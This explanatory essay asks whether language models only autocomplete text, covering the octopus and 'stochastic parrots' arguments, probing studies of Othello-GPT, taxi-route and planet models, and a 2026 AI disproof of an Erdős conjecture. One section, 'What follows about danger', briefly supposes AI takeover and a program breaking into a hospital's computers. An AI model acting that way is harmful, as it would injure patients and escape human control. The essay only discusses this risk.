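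The octopus argument is weakest where Bender and Koller claim that no amount of text would let the octopus keep passing as human. They reason that people always have new things to say, so the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many replies. This assumes that a system without meaning can only memorise. But a system could learn how to add from examples of sums, without ever seeing three apples, and then it wouldn't need a memorised list of answers. Text can evidently teach some of what Bender and Koller thought it couldn't.

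Their argument is stronger about coconuts. An octopus that has only read the word could describe coconuts at length and still fail to pick one out from a pile of fruit. Anyone who counts recognizing a coconut as part of understanding the word should agree that text alone doesn't provide that understanding.

But even if the octopus argument is correct, it applies to a kind of system that most people no longer use, because few current chatbots learn from text alone. Many now take images as well as words, and Bender and Koller accept that a model could learn meaning, at least in part, from text combined with pictures or other information about the world. They give the example of a model that reads all the Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, but never sees what any program does when it runs. Reinforcement learning that runs a model's code against tests provides some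 of this missing information.

### "Stochastic parrots"

Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues introduced the phrase "stochastic parrots" in a 2021 paper on whether language models could be too big. "Stochastic" means involving chance. As Grzankowski and colleagues explain it, a parrot can say "Polly wants a cracker" without knowing what the words mean, and a language model likewise produces sentences that people can interpret but the model can't.

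People often treat the phrase as a synonym for "just autocomplete", but Grzankowski and colleagues separate the two. A parrot copies sounds without predicting anything, while a system that predicts words might, at least in principle, also understand them. Showing that such a system is only parroting takes another argument, most obviously the octopus thought experiment.

The usual reply to the parrot charge is that models do more than repeat. Millière and Buckner argue that models can blend patterns from their training text into something new. Researchers can test this by training a network on commands such as "jump twice", paired with the right actions, and then giving it combinations that were not in the training data. Early neural networks did badly on such tests, but many transformers have since done well or even perfectly, though often with special training. These results are evidence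 against mere repetition, but they don't fully answer Bender, whose complaint was about meaning, because a model could compose new sentences and still not understand them.

### What follows about danger

People also use "just autocomplete" to argue that AI can't be dangerous. Grzankowski and colleagues observe that if everyone believed language models were only next-token predictors, it would be hard to see how they could threaten humanity's existence. In his February 2024 talk *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI*, Aaronson mocked this argument as the religion of "Justaism", whose followers hold that GPT is "justa next-token predictor" or "justa gigantic autocomplete", and that an AI takeover is therefore "justa science-fiction fantasy". Aaronson was working on AI safety at OpenAI at the time.

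Aaronson answers that whether AI truly thinks and what AI will do are separate questions. A commenter had written that GPT doesn't interpret sentences but only seems to. Aaronson replied that in that case GPT won't change civilisation, "it'll only seem-to-change it!" If a program breaks into a hospital's computers, the hospital has the same problem whether or not the program understood what it was doing.

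This works against anyone who relies on the word "just". It works less well against Bender and Koller, who thought that a lack of understanding would show up in what a system can do, as it did with the bear. If they were right, a lack of understanding would make a system less dangerous, because a machine that can't cope with new situations is easier to stop. But comparing models to a phone doesn't help make that case, which has to be argued from what models can and can't do.

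Miles didn't think the comparison was reassuring. The title of his 2023 podcast interview with MLST about AI, *There is a good chance this kills everyone*, leaves little doubt about how seriously he takes the danger. In 2019 he had also said that predicting text well requires real knowledge of the world. People who use the phone comparison to dismiss the risks of AI disagree with him on both points.

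## What predicting the next word teaches a model

Some words are much harder to predict than the last word of "Happy birthday to you", the kind of easy example that people who dismiss chatbots as autocomplete usually have in mind. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, gave the example of a detective story in Clearer Thinking's *What, if anything, do AIs understand?* (2022), a podcast episode from the month before ChatGPT appeared. On the last page, the detective is about to announce who committed the crime, and the next word is the culprit's name. Sutskever argued that a model that is good at guessing this word must have understood "something very significant about the novel".

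Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, made the same argument in reply to the phrase "glorified autocomplete". He said that to be really good at predicting the next word, "you have to understand what's being said", and that critics haven't considered "what it means to have a really good autocomplete". Miles had argued similarly in "Unicorn AI", but the detective story is a harder case than a Spanish surname in the Andes because the clues may be spread over three hundred pages.

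### How good is "really good"?

The argument is about a model that predicts extremely well, and a real model might not be that good. Suppose a novel has six suspects and 100,000 tokens. The usual measure of prediction error for a token, in bits, is −log₂ of the probability that the model gave it. A model that can't tell the suspects apart gives the culprit's name a probability of 1/6, for an error of about 2.6 bits, while a model that has solved the crime has an error of almost zero. If the average error is 3 bits per token, the total for the novel is 300,000 bits, so solving the crime reduces the total by less than one part in 100,000. A model could therefore predict novels very well on average and still be very bad at working out who committed the crime.

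Training does reward even small improvements, though, and keeping track of who knew what helps to predict many other words in the book. A model might also get the name right more easily, by picking the least suspicious guest, or its training data might include a review that gives away the ending. A good test would need a new novel with an unusual plot.

The statistician Andrew Gelman quoted Hinton's reply in *I disagree with Geoff Hinton regarding “glorified autocomplete”* (2023). He wrote that he spends a lot of time in research meetings doing much the same thing as a chatbot. If experts can make useful remarks more or less automatically, a good continuation isn't proof of careful thought. Sutskever also admitted that understanding is "a bit of a nebulous concept", whereas prediction is easy to measure.

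To make the question more precise, researchers ask whether a model has a world model, an internal representation of the situation a text describes, which the model uses to predict. For the detective story, this would include where each suspect was at the time of the murder. Novels are too complicated for a clean test, so most of the evidence comes from sums, board games and street maps.

### Evidence against looking up answers

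The arithmetic of GPT-3, a model with no post-training, was early evidence that a language model could do more than look things up. Brown and colleagues put several worked examples in the prompt and asked it to solve 2,000 random problems of each type. It got 100 per cent of two-digit additions and 98.9 per cent of two-digit subtractions right. With three-digit numbers, it scored 80.2 per cent on addition and 94.2 per cent on subtraction.

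There are only 10,000 ways to add two numbers below 100, so a model could memorise them all, but there are a million ways to add two numbers below 1,000. The researchers searched GPT-3's training text for their three-digit problems, written with either a plus or minus sign or the equivalent word, and found 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. GPT-3 also made the kind of mistakes that people make, such as failing to carry a 1. Adding 457 and 346 without carrying the 1 from 7 + 6, for example, gives 793 instead of 803. A program that couldn't find a sum in a memorised table wouldn't be expected to make that particular mistake.

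Miles discussed these results in a 2020 Computerphile video about GPT-3. According to Summify's *GPT3*, a machine-made summary, the video contrasted "2 + 2 = 4", which a model could easily have memorised, with harder sums that suggested it might have learned rules.

If so, it had learned them badly. GPT-3's accuracy fell to about 25 per cent on four-digit problems and below 10 per cent on five-digit ones. This was harder than doing sums on paper, because GPT-3 had to write the answer immediately, starting from the left, where the digits can depend on carries from the right. But the survey *Language Model Behavior* (2023) reports that models' accuracy at arithmetic depended heavily on how often the numbers appeared in text, which shouldn't affect a system that has mastered addition. The search could also have missed sums written in other forms, such as tables. GPT-3 was evidently calculating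 some of its answers, but with an unreliable method that worked best on familiar numbers.

Arithmetic gives only indirect evidence of what happens inside a model. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) looked inside one directly. They trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on the board game Othello, in which players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap some of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. The training data contained only lists of moves such as "E3", with one token for each of the 60 squares that start empty, and included neither the rules nor a description of the board.

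After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, the model's top prediction was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training. To check for memorisation, the researchers trained another copy, leaving out every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. This removed a quarter of all possible games, but the error rate rose only to 0.02 per cent. The model also couldn't predict legal moves this reliably from the last few moves alone, because whether a move is legal depends on the current colours of the discs, and a disc placed thirty moves ago may have changed colour several times.

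The researchers then looked for the board in the model's activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes its input. They trained a probe, a small separate network, to work out from these numbers whether each square was black, white or empty. At the best layer, the probe misclassified about 1.7 per cent of squares. The same kind of probe misclassified about 26 per cent on a network with random parameters.

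A probe can find information that the model never uses, so Li and colleagues next edited the board. They adjusted the activations until the probe read one square differently, for example as black instead of white, and then let the model make its prediction. Compared with the legal moves on the edited board, the predictions had an average of 0.12 errors, while they would have had 2.68 if the edit had no effect. The edits worked even for boards that could never occur in a real game, and so could not have appeared in a training game (0.06 errors instead of 2.59). It is hard to explain these results unless the model uses something like a board to choose its moves.

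One remaining worry was that the probe, itself a small neural network, might be working out part of the board state instead of reading it from the model's activations. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) addressed this in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* with a much simpler probe, which takes only weighted sums of the activations. It works well if it classifies discs as the current player's or the opponent's, instead of as black or white.

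A third experiment tested whether a model that writes one word at a time can look beyond the next one. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet. They gave it a first line about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it", and the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". The researchers found activity representing "rabbit" at the line break, before the model had written the second line. When they suppressed that activity, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they replaced it with activity representing "green", the model wrote a line that led up to "green".

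Claude was therefore choosing the words in the middle of the line partly to suit a word it hadn't yet written. A phone keyboard that works from counts can't do this. But it makes sense for a next-token predictor to learn it, because human poets often have a rhyme in mind when they start a line, and a model that anticipates the rhyme will better predict the words before it. The experiment doesn't establish that Claude learned this from prediction alone, since Claude had also gone through post-training.

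### Good predictions from a bad map

Othello-GPT is a favourable example, but a high score at prediction can be misleading. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* with a version of Connect 4 that has seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, and continues until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random will make a legal move more than 99 per cent of the time, because columns are rarely full.

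The main experiment used taxi journeys in Manhattan. Each training example gave a starting point, a destination and a list of turns, such as north or south-west. One transformer trained on the shortest routes between places, a second on near-shortest routes that allowed for things like traffic, and a third on random wandering. All three almost always predicted a legal turn. The first model found the shortest route for 97 per cent of the new journeys it planned.

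The researchers then tested whether the models had a consistent map. If two taxis reach the same corner by different streets and are going to the same place, the same onward routes are open to both. A perfect model would score 1. The shortest-route model scored 0.10, the near-shortest model 0.05 and the random-wandering model 0.50. To draw the map implied by the random-wandering model's journeys, the researchers had to include streets that pointed in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist.

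Detours also caused failures. The researchers sometimes replaced a model's turn with the legal turn to which it gave the lowest probability. Doing this at 1 per cent of turns cut the shortest-route model's share of valid journeys from 99 to 66 per cent, and doing it at 10 per cent cut the share to 6 per cent. The random-wandering model still completed about half its journeys with detours at three-quarters of turns.

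In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the activations of these models and came to a different conclusion about the third one. They could identify the taxi's current intersection with at least 90 per cent accuracy for 99.6 per cent of intersections. When they changed the model's record of the taxi's position, in an experiment like the Othello edits, it usually chose the correct turn for the new position. The model also represented most of the streets between intersections.

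They found that the model made mistakes because it lost track of the taxi's position. It stores thousands of intersections as overlapping patterns of activation, and when the signal for the correct one weakens, a wrong one can take over. The model then picks a turn that would be legal somewhere else. This happened mostly on long journeys, which were rare in training. Test destinations were typically 32 moves away, compared with 9 in training. When the researchers strengthened the signal for the correct position, the share of journeys without an illegal turn rose from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent. So Vafa's team was wrong to infer from the strange map that this model had no good internal map, but right that its navigation was unreliable.

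The reply doesn't show that the other two models have good maps. The same method could reliably identify only 12.7 per cent of intersections in the shortest-route model and 17.1 per cent in the near-shortest one. Yet the shortest-route model planned new journeys almost perfectly, so a model can make excellent predictions without a good map.

Othello shows a similar pattern. Vafa and colleagues found that a model trained on random games did well on their tests, while one trained on championship games did badly and failed as soon as they introduced detours. Efficient drivers and expert players tend to stick to sensible routes and positions, so a model can predict them without learning what happens elsewhere. The random training sets were also much larger, which must have helped. But the near-shortest training set had about ten times as many journeys as the shortest-route one, and the map improved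 little, so the variety of the data probably matters too.

Planets are an even starker example. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict where each planet would go next. Its predictions explained more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in position. The researchers then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, and used a program to search for a formula that matched its answers. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two masses and *r* is the distance between them. The program found a different formula for each of five sets of solar systems, and all were nonsense. One was cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't involve distance. The same procedure recovered Newton's law from a comparison model that had the true masses, positions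 and velocities.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) argues that the model's design was partly to blame. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 tokens, and an untrained network has no information that token 3,500 is next to token 3,501. Liu and colleagues gave their transformer ordinary numbers instead, and added random noise during training so that it would learn to recover from small errors. When the transformer was given 100 past positions, its activations contained an almost exact description of each planet's ellipse, the shape that Johannes Kepler had identified before Newton explained it. When it was given only two, the activations contained an almost exact value for the force.

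This shows that a transformer trained on prediction can learn to represent the force, but people who already knew Newton's laws chose the setting that made it do so. Two positions are enough to work out a planet's position and velocity, which are all you need to predict its path around a given sun with Newton's laws. The version that saw 100 positions also made better predictions, so training for accuracy alone would favour ellipses. Finding the force in a model's activations is also an easier test than the one Vafa's team used, which asked the model to apply the force to a new task.

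In these experiments, models learned whatever structure helped them predict their training data, and sometimes nothing more. Vafa and colleagues also found this in Othello. When they trained models further to reproduce the board, some got squares wrong but still got "enough of" the board right to work out the legal moves. This is compatible with the earlier finding that Othello-GPT uses a representation of the board, since a model can use a representation that is accurate only where its predictions require it.

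Chatbots train on much more varied data than taxi routes, but they can be inconsistent too. In the 2024 study, GPT-4 solved all of a set of simple seating puzzles, but scored only 0.21 out of 1 on a test of whether it treated two sets of clues with the same meaning alike. GPT-4 is now old, and newer models may do better. Sutskever, who gave the detective example in 2022, later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in the interview *Ilya Sutskever* that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

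### A new result in mathematics

By 2026, there was much stronger evidence that AI systems can go beyond their training text. In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Four points at the corners of a unit square give four such pairs, and squashing the square into a diamond made of two equilateral triangles gives five. Erdős conjectured that for *n* points the maximum grows only slightly faster than *n*, more slowly than *n*^1.01 or any other fixed power above 1. The disproof means that, for some fixed power above 1, there are arbitrarily large sets of points with more such pairs than that power of *n*. The Decoder (2026) reported that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof.

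This refutes the claim that such systems can only repeat familiar text, because there was no disproof to repeat. The model presumably combined techniques from existing mathematics, as human mathematicians do, but using them to settle an 80-year-old question is far beyond what people usually mean by autocomplete.

The result is weaker evidence of what next-word prediction can teach by itself, because post-training also contributed, and it would be hard to tell how much of the proof was due to each stage. GPT-3's arithmetic and Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board are more modest achievements, but they are better evidence about prediction alone.

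The proof also doesn't settle whether the model is conscious, since it would be just as correct if the model had no experiences. Whether the model understands mathematics depends partly on what "understands" means. In Quanta Magazine's *Will AI Ever Understand Language Like Humans?*, the computer scientist Ellie Pavlick calls understanding "a shorthand for a collection of things", which might include making correct inferences, behaving consistently and perhaps simply being human. A model that can disprove Erdős's conjecture is clearly good at making correct inferences. But the proof doesn't show how consistent the model is on other problems, and the model isn't human.
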